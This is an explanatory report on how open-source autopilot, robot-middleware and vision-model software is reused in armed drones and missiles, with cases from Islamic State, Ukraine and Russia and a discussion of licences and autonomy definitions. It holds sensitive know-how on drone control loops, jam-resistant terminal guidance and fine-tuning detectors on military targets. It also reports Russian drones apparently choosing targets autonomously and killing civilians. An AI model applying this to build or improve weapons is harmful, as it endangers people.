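# Open-source robotics and decision-making AI in weapons: how it is reused, why licences do not prevent it, and how releases can be governed

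## What open robotics and decision-making software is, and what dual use means

Open-source robotics software lets machines sense their surroundings, move and choose what to do next, and its authors publish the code for anyone to use, change and pass on. Much of it comes from hobbyists, universities and companies who intend it for civilian work such as mapping, farming, filming and inspecting bridges for cracks. Armed forces and armed groups also use it. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, credit openness with lowering the cost of entry, making research reproducible and speeding up development. They add that people who want to build weapons gain the same benefits, and that arms-control talks have given this little attention. The public argument over open release has mostly concerned large AI models rather than robots.

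### The software of an inspection drone

The lowest layer of a small four-rotor drone that photographs wind-turbine blades is its flight controller, a circuit board with a processor and motion sensors. Even this hardware can be open, as with the Pixhawk project, which publishes board designs that many manufacturers build. Pixhawk is one of the projects under the Dronecode Foundation, a US non-profit within the Linux Foundation.

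The autopilot is software that runs on the board, keeps the vehicle stable and makes it follow a planned route. It uses the same control loop whatever the purpose of the flight. Many times a second, it combines readings from gyroscopes, accelerometers and satellite positioning to estimate where the drone is and how far it is tilted. It compares that estimate with the planned position, computes the tilt needed to close the gap, and sets the speed of each motor accordingly. If a gust pushes the drone sideways, the next estimate reflects the change in position, and the autopilot adjusts the motors to correct it.

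PX4 and ArduPilot are two large open autopilots. ArduPilot runs on vehicles including planes, helicopters, ground rovers and submarines. Its developers say it is fairly easy to move to new hardware because a layer of code hides the differences between circuit boards. Betaflight has a narrower purpose, which is to stabilise racing and stunt drones that a person steers using video from the drone's own camera. The Linux Foundation's *Autopilot & Flight Control Software*, a public dashboard, lists 9,910 contributors to PX4, 6,461 to Betaflight and 5,685 to ArduPilot.

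Middleware sits above the autopilot and passes messages between programs. The inspector draws a route around the turbine in QGroundControl, an open ground station that runs on a laptop. The laptop sends the route to the drone in a format called MAVLink, and the drone reports its position and battery level in the same format. Because PX4 and ArduPilot both use MAVLink, one ground station works with either.

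Heavier computing usually happens on a second, more powerful computer aboard the drone, where the common middleware is ROS 2, the second generation of the Robot Operating System. Despite its name, it is a set of libraries and tools that runs on top of an ordinary operating system. A camera program, for example, publishes its images on a named channel, and any other program that subscribes to the channel receives them. Neither program depends on how the other works internally, so an engineer can replace one without changing the rest. This is equally convenient for a company that wants a better crack detector and for anyone who wants to put the same drone to a different use.

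The perception layer uses raw sensor data to determine how far away the blade is, whether a dark line is a crack or a shadow, and where the drone is when the satellite signal drops out. Developers generally build object-recognition programs with machine learning, training them on many example images instead of writing the rules by hand. The autopilot projects allow developers to add such software. *PX4's Modular Architecture* lists computer vision and navigation without GPS among the things that outside programs can add through the autopilot's interfaces.

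The top layer chooses actions. On a simple inspection drone, it is a short list of rules: fly to the next point, take a picture, go home when the battery runs low. On a more advanced drone, the software might have to choose between taking a closer look at a suspicious mark and finishing the route. Engineers can still write rules for this, or they can use reinforcement learning, which trains the software by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The software might earn a point for each stretch of blade it photographs and receive a heavy penalty for a collision. Since crashes are expensive, the trials mostly take place in a simulator. Behaviour that works in simulation often fails outdoors, a problem roboticists call the reality gap.

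A newer option is the vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) explains that it works much like a chatbot, which produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a small unit such as a piece of a word. A vision-language-action model makes the same kind of prediction over a sequence of image and word tokens, and its output controls the robot. In principle, the inspector could type "look at the underside of the third blade" and leave the route to the model.

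Two terms cover this top layer. Embodied AI is AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a robot, drone or vehicle. Perlo and colleagues describe it as combining the body of a classical factory robot, which has little autonomy, with the autonomy of a software agent, though they concede that the term is partly marketing. Decision-making AI is the wider category of AI that selects actions in pursuit of a goal, with or without a body. It includes programs that play poker, schedule deliveries or recommend plans to a commander.

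Open toolkits exist for the upper layers too. LeRobot, from the AI company Hugging Face, provides models, data and training code for robots, and OpenVLA is a vision-language-action model that academic researchers developed mainly for robot arms. Isaac Lab, from the chip maker Nvidia, trains robots in simulation, and JSBSim simulates aircraft flight. RLlib and DI-engine are general libraries for reinforcement learning, and OpenSpiel is a collection of games for research on strategic decisions.

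### Open source, open weights and licences

Open-source software, in the strict sense, is software whose code anyone may use, change and pass on for any purpose, including weapons. A licence that forbids specific uses, called a use-restricted licence, does not meet the standard definition of open source, even if the code is free to download.

Open-source licences come in two main families. A permissive licence, such as MIT, BSD or Apache 2.0, requires little more than keeping the copyright notices. The main parts of PX4 have a permissive licence, so a company may build them into a closed commercial product as long as it includes the original notice and the licence text. A copyleft licence, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), requires anyone who distributes a modified version to do so under the same terms. The main parts of ArduPilot are under a copyleft licence, so a manufacturer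 that sells drones with its own modified ArduPilot must make the modified source code available to its customers.

| Component | Layer | Maintainer or host | Licence | Family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PX4 flight stack | Autopilot | Dronecode Foundation | BSD 3-Clause | Permissive |
| PX4 middleware | Messages inside the autopilot | Dronecode Foundation | BSD | Permissive |
| Pixhawk designs | Flight-controller hardware | Dronecode Foundation | CC BY-SA 3.0 | Same terms for adapted designs |
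| PX4 User Guide | Documentation | Dronecode Foundation | CC BY 4.0 | Credit only |
| ArduPilot Copter, Plane and Rover | Autopilot | ArduPilot community | GPL, version 3 or later | Copyleft |
| ArduPilot Antenna Tracker | Aiming a ground antenna at the vehicle | ArduPilot community | GPL, version 3 or later | Copyleft |
| Mission Planner | Ground station | ArduPilot community | GPL, version 3 or later | Copyleft |

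PX4 also requires all contributions to be under the BSD licence, with no further constraints on use, according to its *Licenses* page. A volunteer could not, for example, contribute a new navigation feature on the condition that it be kept out of weapons.

The valuable part of a trained machine-learning model is often its parameters, also called weights, rather than its code. These are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds to an input. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its code and training data are public. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, without the developer seeing how they use it, and can train it further for a new task. Many open-weight models come with conditions on use, so a model can be open-weight without being open source. Meta's Llama language models are open-weight,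 and Righetti and Boulanin cite reports that both the US and Chinese militaries use them.

### Two meanings of dual use

People who write about this software call it dual-use in two different senses. In the ordinary sense, a dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. Righetti and Boulanin trace the term to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which in the 1990s wanted a word for technologies that were behind weapons of mass destruction and also had peaceful purposes. Specialists in arms control and export control still use the term in roughly that way.

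The broader meaning of dual use comes from debates about the social effects of technology. In this sense, a dual-use technology has an intended purpose that is good, or at least not bad, and "a secondary purpose or use which ..." that its developers did not intend. Righetti and Boulanin adopt this definition because it covers crime, terrorism and surveillance as well as war.

A use can fit one sense of dual use and not the other. A stalker who flies a camera drone outside someone's window is using it for a harm its makers did not intend, so the drone is dual-use in the broader sense even though this use is not military. PX4 is the opposite case. Its developers say publicly that vehicles running it serve in commercial, defence and research work. An army's use of PX4 makes it dual-use in the ordinary sense, but it is hard to call that use unintended when the developers advertise it. It is also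 not obvious whose intention should count when software has thousands of contributors.

Almost anything qualifies as dual use under the broader meaning, so Righetti and Boulanin grade technologies by risk. They note that someone could misuse an open-source surgical robot to hurt a patient, but that flight-control software carries a higher risk because direct misuse is more likely and a machine that can travel can do harm on a larger scale.

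### Lawful, unwelcome and criminal uses

Righetti and Boulanin also insist that military use is not necessarily misuse. States may lawfully arm themselves, and soldiers defending a country against invasion may depend on the same autopilot that a surveyor uses. ROS-M, a version of the Robot Operating System that supports the development of military robots, is an example of lawful military use. Whether a particular weapon built with such software is lawful depends on what it does and how soldiers use it, not on where its code came from.

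Use against the makers' wishes is a separate matter. Boston Dynamics, which makes four-legged and humanoid robots, prohibits the weaponisation of its general-purpose machines. A buyer who mounted a gun on one would break the company's rules, even if the buyer were a government acting within the law. Makers can also have wishes that they never put into binding terms. Open Robotics, the organisation long responsible for ROS, joined Boston Dynamics, Unitree (a Chinese robot maker) and others in an open letter calling for regulation of weaponised general-purpose robots, but the ROS code stayed free to use for any purpose.

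Using this software for crime or terrorism is wrong whatever its makers think. The Islamic State group has for years used shop-bought drones with open-source ground-control software in attacks in the Middle East.

Much confusion in this debate comes from treating these cases as one. Checking the identity of people who download a sensitive package would hinder a terrorist cell, but it may do nothing to stop a ministry of defence that can hire its own programmers. Laws against terrorism will not satisfy a developer who objects to all military work.

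### Autonomous weapon systems

A weapon that contains open robotics software is not necessarily autonomous. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) governs how the department develops and fields autonomous weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further input from its operator. The definition includes weapons whose operator can stop an attack, provided the weapon can carry on without the operator's input.

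The 2012 version used the term "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the revision dropped the word "human", but the meaning did not change because the new glossary defines an operator as a person.

The directive distinguishes this category from semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track, identify and rank possible targets, and steer itself in the final approach, as long as a person decides which ones to attack. A "specific group" means something like one particular formation of tanks, not every tank of a given model.

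The definition applies fairly clearly to the layers of the inspection drone's software. An autopilot and a messaging system do not select targets. If a drone runs both and carries a warhead while a pilot steers it by video, it is a weapon built on open software but not an autonomous weapon system. Adding a perception program that keeps a vehicle the pilot has chosen in view after the radio link fails makes the weapon semi-autonomous. It becomes autonomous when software also chooses the vehicle.

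Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on how it is used as well as on its code. Noah Tan, in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026), gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the US arms company Anduril. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. The same drone would fall into a different category under different orders. Autonomy also does not require modern AI. Israel's Harpy, which could detect and attack radar transmitters in the early 1990s, arguably already met the definition.

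The directive's wording may change. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and required a review every year after that. In *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the new text should cover the software that assigns targets and directs the force, as well as drones and munitions. Under their definition, a program on a server that chose targets and sent drones against them without a person's approval would itself be an autonomous weapon system, even if the drones only carried out its commands.

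## Flight-control and robot software in armed drones

An autopilot does the same job in an attack drone as in a drone that photographs turbine blades, so armies and armed groups can use flight software that hobbyists wrote. How much the software contributes varies widely between cases, as does the quality of the evidence.

### One control loop for any load

The autopilot's loop begins by estimating the drone's position, speed and tilt, and no single sensor is good enough for this. For example, gyroscope errors build up over time, and satellite positions vary by a few metres. According to *Drone controller*, a developer page from the French drone maker Parrot, the software in its drones runs 200 times a second and combines satellite positioning, motion sensors, a barometer, a magnetometer, an ultrasonic sensor and a downward-facing camera.

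PX4's *Controller Diagrams* shows how the autopilot gets from the estimate to the motors through a series of controllers, each of which feeds the next. If the drone is two metres short of its next point, the first controller turns that gap into a speed, which is higher for a larger gap, up to a set limit. The second compares that speed with the actual speed and calculates an acceleration. A four-rotor drone can only push along the axis of its rotors, so it has to lean to move sideways. The autopilot therefore converts the acceleration into a tilt angle and a thrust. If the motors cannot deliver enough thrust for both height and sideways movement, PX4 gives height priority. A third controller compares the desired tilt with the measured tilt and sets a rate of rotation. A fourth adjusts the motors until the gyroscopes register that rate, by which time a new estimate has arrived.

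Some of the controllers respond to more than the current error. The speed controller also adds up past errors, so its correction gradually grows if a steady wind keeps pushing the drone off course. It also responds to how fast the error is changing, which helps prevent overshooting.

For planes, PX4 uses the same cycle of estimating, comparing and correcting, but it calculates the corrections differently because raising a plane's nose both makes it climb and slows it down. It treats height and speed as two forms of energy, whose total is ½mv² + mgh (m is the plane's mass, v its speed, h its height and g the acceleration due to gravity). PX4 uses the throttle to change the total and the angle of the nose to convert one form into the other.

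These calculations use no information about what the aircraft is carrying or why it is flying. A heavy load may require an engineer to retune the controllers, but a box of medicine and an explosive of the same weight and shape would need the same retuning. The developers therefore could not write a control loop that worked for surveyors but not for soldiers. Any restriction would have to be outside the loop, for instance in a list of places where the drone may not fly.

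A military user who adopts this code gets tested estimation and control, support for many vehicles and sensors, and a ground station for planning routes, all of which took other people years to engineer. The Linux Foundation dashboard *Drone & Flight Controller Firmware* values PX4's software at $622 million and lists 994 organisations and thousands of contributors. The user still has to provide the aircraft, radios, munition and trained crew. Somebody also has to find the target, because an autopilot can fly to a coordinate but cannot discover that an ammunition depot is there.

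### The Islamic State's ground-control software

Militants wanted autopilots before free ones became common. *On the Horizon*, a history of terrorist drone use from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, describes how members of the Virginia Jihad Network in the United States tried in the 2000s to obtain autopilot modules and video transmitters for the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba. The ArduPilot project started only in 2007.

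By the middle of the next decade, the Islamic State could download the software it needed. Righetti and Boulanin give "QGround" as an example of the open-source software it used, presumably meaning QGroundControl, the turbine inspector's ground station. They add that such software and commercial drones also helped the group get around no-fly zones. They are reporting the findings of two earlier studies of the group's drones, and they do not say which aircraft the software controlled or how often.

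Documents that the group left behind in Mosul are consistent with this account but do not confirm it. The Combating Terrorism Center (2017) examined 21 of them, all apparently from 2015. They included a standard four-page form on which drone operators recorded the type of mission, the people involved and the coordinates of waypoints along the route. Flying by waypoints requires an autopilot and some kind of planning software, but the center does not name either. The two completed forms were both for training flights. The goods on the purchase lists were readily available online, and one industry expert thought a "sophisticated high schooler" could have assembled them.

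The drones became a serious weapon for a short time. General Raymond Thomas, who led US Special Operations Command, recalled a day in early 2017 when 70 drones were in the air and nearly halted the Iraqi advance. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018) puts the peak at between 60 and more than 100 bombing attacks a month that spring, across Iraq and Syria. Military officials believed the attacks killed more than a dozen people in all. A surgeon in Mosul estimated his hospital alone was receiving at least ten wounded a day. By September 2017, reported sightings had fallen to seven for the month.

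Rassler attributes the programme's growth mainly to simple designs, central organisation and purchasing. The group and its front companies bought drones and components from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries, and it held territory with factories where it could modify them. Rassler mentions software only briefly. The group reportedly got around the coalition's attempted no-fly zone for commercial drones over Mosul, in part with "smart software adjustments", though he was not sure the method worked.

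A shop-bought quadcopter comes with its maker's flight software installed. A free ground station would probably have been more useful for the fixed-wing aircraft that the group built or assembled. This evidence does not make a strong case that the campaign depended on open code. Other armed groups have since mostly taken the same approach, and *On the Horizon* describes Islamic State and al-Qaeda affiliates across Africa using commercial drones for reconnaissance and for directing attacks.

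### Betaflight on both sides in Ukraine

In Ukraine the connection between open code and weapons is much more direct. Betaflight, the racing-drone software, mainly handles the inner part of the control loop, turning the pilot's stick movements into rotations of the drone. Steering by the drone's own video, known as first-person view (FPV), needs no planned route and suits a cheap drone that a soldier steers into a vehicle or a trench.

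Righetti and Boulanin report that Ukrainian manufacturers now use Betaflight widely in such one-way attack drones. Their source is a *Forbes* article from February 2024 about Ukraine making its own flight-controller boards to reduce its dependence on China. Open software makes that substitution easier because a board from a new factory can run the program that pilots and technicians already know.

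Russia can use the same open software as Ukraine. *How Software Modifications Affects Drone Warfare*, from the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences, reports that an "overwhelming majority" of the drones both sides fly in Ukraine rely on open software such as Betaflight and ELRS, a radio-control link. Russian developers have adapted this public code for their FPV drones, and their private modifications have helped Russian units counter Ukrainian electronic warfare, such as jamming of the radio signals between pilot and drone.

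Russian forces have also used closed software on a large scale. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Russian developers had modified the firmware of drones made by the Chinese company DJI. The developers say they have installed it on about 200,000 drones. They do not offer it for public download but distribute it through a network of service centres, whose laptops receive updates from a remote server. When hackers attacked the system, the developers said the firmware was safe but told drone operators to disconnect the laptops as a precaution. A Russian security expert thought the server was the likely target. An army that modifies a consumer product can evidently equip a very large fleet without help from an open-source project, but it then depends on a central supplier.

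### ArduPilot and Operation Spider's Web

On June 1, 2025, the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) attacked Russia's long-range bombers on the ground with small drones that it had smuggled into the country. Ukraine said it used 117 of them, as Horowitz reports in *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web Shows Future Drone Warfare*. The drones came out of cargo trucks near the air bases. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) lists five targets: Olenegorsk, Belaya, Ukrainka, Ryazan-Dyagilevo and Ivanovo-Severnyy. The strike on Ukrainka failed because the munitions exploded on the way there. Two of the bases that Ukraine hit were more than 1,000 miles from its territory, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?*

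These were FPV drones, but ArduPilot did more of the flying than Betaflight would have done. Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) reports that ArduPilot handled the drones' navigation and let them continue along their paths autonomously. Sina's *开源软件+商用硬件，成就俄乌战场"AI无人机"* (2026), an article from *China Aviation News*, relays a fuller account from CSIS, in which the autopilot kept controlling the drone's attitude, heading and altitude when the control signal arrived late or dropped out. This matters a great deal over a slow connection, because the pilot is reacting to an outdated picture. Some reports also describe AI that had learned the bombers' weak spots from museum aircraft, but that is perception software and not part of ArduPilot's control loop.

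People and trucks, not ArduPilot, got the drones across Russia after 18 months of secret planning, as Hamill wrote in *Battlefield vibe coding and the open source future of drone warfare* (2025). CEPA's *Ukraine Attack The Spider's Web Still Needs Humans* infers from the long preparation that Ukraine combined satellite reconnaissance, intercepted signals and local informants. The trucks passed through Russian security controls unnoticed, and the short distance from truck to runway left the air defences almost no time to respond. A country with ArduPilot but without the agents, trucks and intelligence could not have repeated the operation.

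The losses are disputed. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* reported soon after the attack that analysts who studied satellite images and video had found fewer damaged aircraft than Ukraine had claimed.

| Who gave the figure | Aircraft | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| SBU | 41 damaged or destroyed | The Insider |
| Ukrainian government sources | 41 hit, of which "at least 13" destroyed | CSIS |
| United States | About 20 hit, of which 10 wrecked | Hamill |
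| Independent image analysts | 15 destroyed in satellite images; up to 23 in drone footage | The Insider |
| Russian Defence Ministry | Several damaged; disputes the extent | Horowitz |

President Zelenskyy said that the attack had damaged or destroyed 34 percent of the bombers that Russia uses to launch cruise missiles. The claim grew as others repeated it. 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* reported that the drones had wiped out a third of the strategic bombers, and Jason Short, one of ArduPilot's creators, wrote that they had taken out half. Small drones running hobbyist software destroyed ten military aircraft even by the US estimate, the lowest that gives a number.

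Short was astonished and wrote, "I just wanted to make flying robots." His co-founder Chris Anderson called the news "crazy". Anderson had built an early prototype from a Lego robotics kit, according to Rudra's *This Open Source Software Was Used in Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia*. The project's developers had voted some years earlier to stay out of weapons work, according to a reply in the ArduPilot forum thread *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*

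Ukraine has reportedly put the same autopilot into much larger weapons. According to the Sina article, journalists who examined the FP-5 Flamingo at a European defence exhibition in June 2026 concluded that it used ArduPilot. The Flamingo is a cruise missile with a range of up to 3,000 kilometres and a warhead of about 1,150 kilograms. The article's author also infers that the FP-1, a long-range attack drone, runs ArduPilot, because its wreckage contains a Cube Orange flight computer. The Cube Orange is made by the Australian company CubePilot, and the latest version sells for roughly $220 to $280. The inference is plausible but weak, since the Cube can also run PX4.

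Export controls prevent Russian manufacturers from buying Cube flight computers in bulk through regular channels, and the computers have not turned up widely in Russian drones. The first known example came in March 2026, from the wreckage of a Klyn, an attack drone that costs about $55,000. It shows that Russia has used hardware designed around open autopilots, but not which autopilot was on board. Amanda Brock, who heads the British open-source organisation OpenUK, told Hamill that Russia could use ArduPilot just as Ukraine had.

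Evidence from other regions is weaker. The user who started the ArduPilot forum thread reported seeing images every day of military drones, especially in the Middle East, that used Cube or Pixhawk boards or the Mission Planner ground station, but this is one person's impression from pictures.

### Auterion and the commercial route from PX4

Some developers of open autopilots sell to armed forces themselves. Lorenz Meier, who started the PX4 autopilot as a student in Zurich, co-founded Auterion, a US company that grew out of the project.

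In 2026 Auterion took on a $100 million contract to equip 50,000 Shrike attack drones from the Ukrainian manufacturer SkyFall, according to *La société américaine Auterion va équiper 50 000 drones Shrike ukrainiens* on the French site Developpez.com. That is about $2,000 a drone if the whole sum goes on the equipment. Auterion's system takes over for the last part of the attack, tracking the target and steering the drone towards it even if jamming blocks satellite positioning or the radio link fails. It runs on affordable chips. Under the Pentagon's definitions, a drone that pursues a target an operator has selected would be semi-autonomous, although the article's headline describes the Shrikes as able to track and strike autonomously.

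Anyone can download the open-source PX4 flight stack, including the estimation and control code that Auterion started from. Auterion's drone operating system, AuterionOS, and its terminal guidance are commercial products, which PX4's permissive licence allows the company to keep closed. Outsiders therefore cannot assume that a Shrike carries the public version of PX4, or learn from that version how the guidance system follows a target.

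This division affects how much blame or credit open code deserves. Ukraine is paying here for the ability to hit a target after the radio link fails, which comes from the proprietary layer. Open code gave Auterion a mature foundation and a large pool of engineers who already knew it.

### ROS-M, a military branch of the Robot Operating System

The US military has organised its reuse of open robot software more formally than any of the drone makers. Towler and Bries (2018) wrote in *ROS-Military* that the progress of its autonomous vehicles had been "disappointingly slow" despite decades of investment. Their remedy was a central registry of robot software components for defence, with common standards and a community of developers, so that each new project could build on the last.

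ROS-M consists of software packages, tools and working arrangements built on the civilian Robot Operating System (ROS). The U.S. Army's *GVSC Releases Open Source Robot Data Recording Tool* (2020) describes a "trusted community" of government and industry developers who collect, maintain and share reusable packages for military robots. ROS's modular design suits this arrangement because different contractors can supply different parts of a vehicle's software. According to Robotics 24/7's *DoD Chooses Stratom for Stage II of Modular Autonomy and Robotic Software*, the Defense Department gets the benefits of open-source development while keeping tight control over the code.

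The best-known product of this work is the Robotic Technology Kernel (RTK), the Army's collection of autonomy software for ground vehicles. It runs on the RCV-L, a light robotic combat vehicle. MilitarySpot's *Marines Adopt Army Autonomous Software for ROGUE Vehicles* (2021) reported that the Marine Corps had also adopted it for a missile launcher, mounted on an unmanned truck chassis, intended to attack ships from land.

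Code has also passed from the military to civilian users. In 2020 the Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center released Data DirectoR, a program for recording data from robots, to the entire ROS community, so a university laboratory studying warehouse robots could use it as easily as a defence contractor.

Reuse also makes the military dependent on civilian developers' schedules. ROS-M and RTK were built on the first version of ROS, whose developers planned to end support for its last release in 2025. The Defense Department hired a team that includes Stratom, a maker of autonomous ground vehicles, to move the RTK modules to ROS 2, according to Robotics & Automation News' *US DoD selects Stratom to migrate robotic systems from ROS-1 to ROS-2*. The department could have maintained the old version itself, but it would have lost the free improvements that made ROS attractive.

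*We need to talk about ROSM, RTK, WMI, GVSC, Weaponization*, a community member's post on the Open Robotics forum, accuses the companies behind the open letter against weaponised robots of hypocrisy. It quotes project material about integrating an RTK sensor package on four of Boston Dynamics' Spot robots, and argues that a company supports weaponisation if it knowingly supplies the software and machines such projects depend on. The post is one person's polemic, and it does not show that Boston Dynamics helped with the work or that anyone armed those four robots. The discussion does suggest that civilian contributors may know little about where their code goes, since one person who replied had never heard of ROS-M before that day.

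## Open perception and robot-control models in weapons

Perception software, which identifies what appears in a drone's camera images, often starts from a model that someone else has trained and published. Armed forces reuse these models much as they reuse flight code, but they usually have to train a model further before it is useful to them.

### How developers adapt a published vision model

Suppose the turbine inspector wants software that marks cracks in photographs of blades. Training a model from scratch would take an enormous number of hand-labelled images and a lot of expensive computing, and that many photographs of cracked blades may not exist. Engineers avoid this problem in three steps.

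The first stage is pretraining, which is usually someone else's work. A laboratory or company trains a neural network, a program with many layers of simple calculations, on a large collection of ordinary photographs. The early layers learn to respond to edges and patches of colour, the middle layers to textures and simple shapes, and the last layers to whole objects. The model's parameters store what it has learned, so anyone who downloads them gets the result without paying for the training. YOLO ("You Only Look Once") is a popular family of models that find and label the objects in an image in a single pass. The published versions already recognise everyday objects, as well as people.

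The inspector's engineers then fine-tune the model, which means they continue its training on a small set of new pictures, in this case of blades with the cracks marked. Whenever the model misses a crack or mistakes a shadow for one, the training program slightly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. A few thousand pictures may be enough, because pretraining has already taught the model to detect features that cracks share with other things in photographs, such as edges. It only has to learn the combinations of edges and textures that make up a crack.

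Finally, the engineers compress the model to fit the drone's small onboard chip. Storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 32 cuts the memory needed by three quarters, from 400 megabytes to 100 for a model with 100 million parameters. Engineers can also remove parameters that have little effect on the output. Both methods may reduce accuracy, but a drone needs most of its power to stay in the air. *Improving Autonomous Nano-drones Performance via Automated End-to-End Optimization and Deployment of DNNs* (2026) reports that about 5 to 15 percent is available for electronics. The smallest drones it describes are about 10 centimetres across and have a few watts of power in total and a few megabytes of memory.

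These steps are the same whatever the new pictures show, so an army can follow them with pictures of military vehicles. Its main difficulty is getting enough good pictures.

### Open vision software in Ukrainian drones

Kateryna Bondar's CSIS report *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and US manufacturers. She found that Ukrainian engineers increasingly start from open computer-vision frameworks and existing models because these save time and money, which matters most for drones they expect to lose. They also prefer small models trained on small datasets, because these models run on cheap chips and developers can retrain them quickly when the enemy changes its camouflage.

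A volunteer team called Avengers, now part of the Ministry of Defence, began in 2022 by labelling footage from roadside cameras to train its models. When Russian forces withdrew from northern Ukraine, their vehicles disappeared from most of those roads, and the models became less useful. Avengers had to switch to drone footage, in which the angle, the resolution and the size of the objects all varied. It wrote common labelling rules, and volunteers and companies helped with the work. It also built a separate test set with pictures of tanks in different colours, in bushes or under anti-drone nets. On drone footage, small specialised models were much more accurate than a single comprehensive one.

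The ministry does not publish this dataset, but it lets vetted manufacturers train their models on selected parts of it inside a protected environment. An open model therefore provides a general ability to pick out shapes, and the closed footage adds aerial examples of Russian vehicles. Companies can make some progress without the ministry's data. ZIR System trained its target-recognition software on publicly available data, and it uses ArduPilot in its work towards full autonomy. Fitting its kit to a new type of drone still takes between several weeks and a month.

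One important use of onboard AI is last-mile navigation, which works like the guidance system Auterion supplies for the Shrike. The pilot finds and confirms a target, and the software steers the drone through the final approach. This makes the weapon semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions.

According to CSIS's Ukraine study, autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that successfully engage their targets from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent, and reduces the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. These figures are consistent, since a unit would need about eight attempts on average at a 12 percent success rate and between one and two at 75 percent. However, both sets of figures probably reflect the same experience rather than separate measurements.

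The success rates are estimates that several interviewees from military organisations and companies agreed on. Nobody ran a trial in which similar pilots attacked similar targets with and without the software, and some of the companies in the study sell it. Highly skilled pilots typically succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time without help, so for them the improvement would be closer to a doubling than to the fivefold increase implied by the headline figures. "Success" is also a fairly loose term, since the drone is likely to hit a tank but not necessarily at its most vulnerable point.

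In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equivalent to about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones of all kinds that its industry built that year. However much the software improved each drone, it cannot have accounted for much of what Ukrainian drones achieved in 2024.

Neither figure measures the effect of openness. The success rates compare drones with and without autonomous navigation, and a closed program that tracked targets equally well would produce the same improvement. To measure the effect of openness, a researcher would have to compare the time and money that similar teams needed with and without open software. Bondar reports that engineers find open components faster and cheaper, which is believable, but she does not say by how much.

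Closed civilian software can also end up in military use. The US company Skydio developed its tracking software for consumer drones that followed athletes, and later adapted it for the reconnaissance drones it sends to Ukraine. Tomahawk cruise missiles were already navigating by matching camera images to stored pictures of the ground in the 1980s, according to Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a study of Russian autonomous weapons. Open models probably matter most to small companies. The Fourth Law, for example, makes a camera-and-computer guidance module that costs around $50 to $100, and at that price it would be hard to recover the cost of developing every component from scratch.

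Ukrainian companies encrypt the AI software on their drones to keep it secret, because an enemy who captures a drone can copy its hardware within weeks. They would have little reason to encrypt it if everything of value in the software were already public.

### The V2U and Russia's use of open models

Bondar's Ukraine study found no full autonomy on the battlefield. Even in December 2024, when Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with only ground robots and drones, people operated the machines remotely. Her later CSIS study, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (April 2026), concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. The study uses official documents, media reports, more than 150 Russian Telegram channels and interviews with Ukrainian military personnel and foreign experts. Its account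 of what is inside the V2U comes largely from Ukrainian examinations of captured drones.

The V2U is a fairly crude aircraft that can carry a warhead of up to three kilograms over 40 to 60 kilometres. Its computer is a civilian Nvidia module. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) reports such modules in several Russian weapons.

The best evidence that the V2U operates alone is that those Ukraine intercepted in October and November 2025 had no modem or other means of communication, so no operator could have steered them or picked a target for them in flight. V2Us intercepted in June and July had LTE modems, which connect to mobile phone networks. An operator could still have chosen a location for the later drones before launch.

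The V2U's software is some evidence that the drone chooses its own targets. It reportedly runs YOLOv5, an open version of YOLO, with further training to recognise vehicles, infrastructure and human activity. A drone flying to a fixed location would have less need of such a program. According to CSIS's Russia study, the recognition depends on contrast, shape and motion, not on the type of object. But YOLOv5 is designed to sort objects into types, which leaves some doubt about how the V2U selects a target.

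The V2U's behaviour is harder to interpret. In May 2025, seven of them reportedly left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. V2Us still had modems in the following two months, so an operator might have redirected the group. Bondar also suggests that the drones coordinate their flight by recognising markings on each other's wings, but says she cannot confirm this.

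Evidence from 2026 strengthens the case that Russia has such weapons. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarises reporting by *The New York Times*, describes an explosion near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on July 6 that killed three people. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone, with experimental autonomous-targeting software. Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026) reports that investigators found its object-recognition code in the wreckage, unencrypted and still readable. The code is more informative than a missing modem because it can show what the drone was programmed to detect. The V2U may also have become more common. Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) reports that, according to a technology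 adviser to President Zelenskyy, AI-driven V2Us attacked petrol stations in Kharkiv in May.

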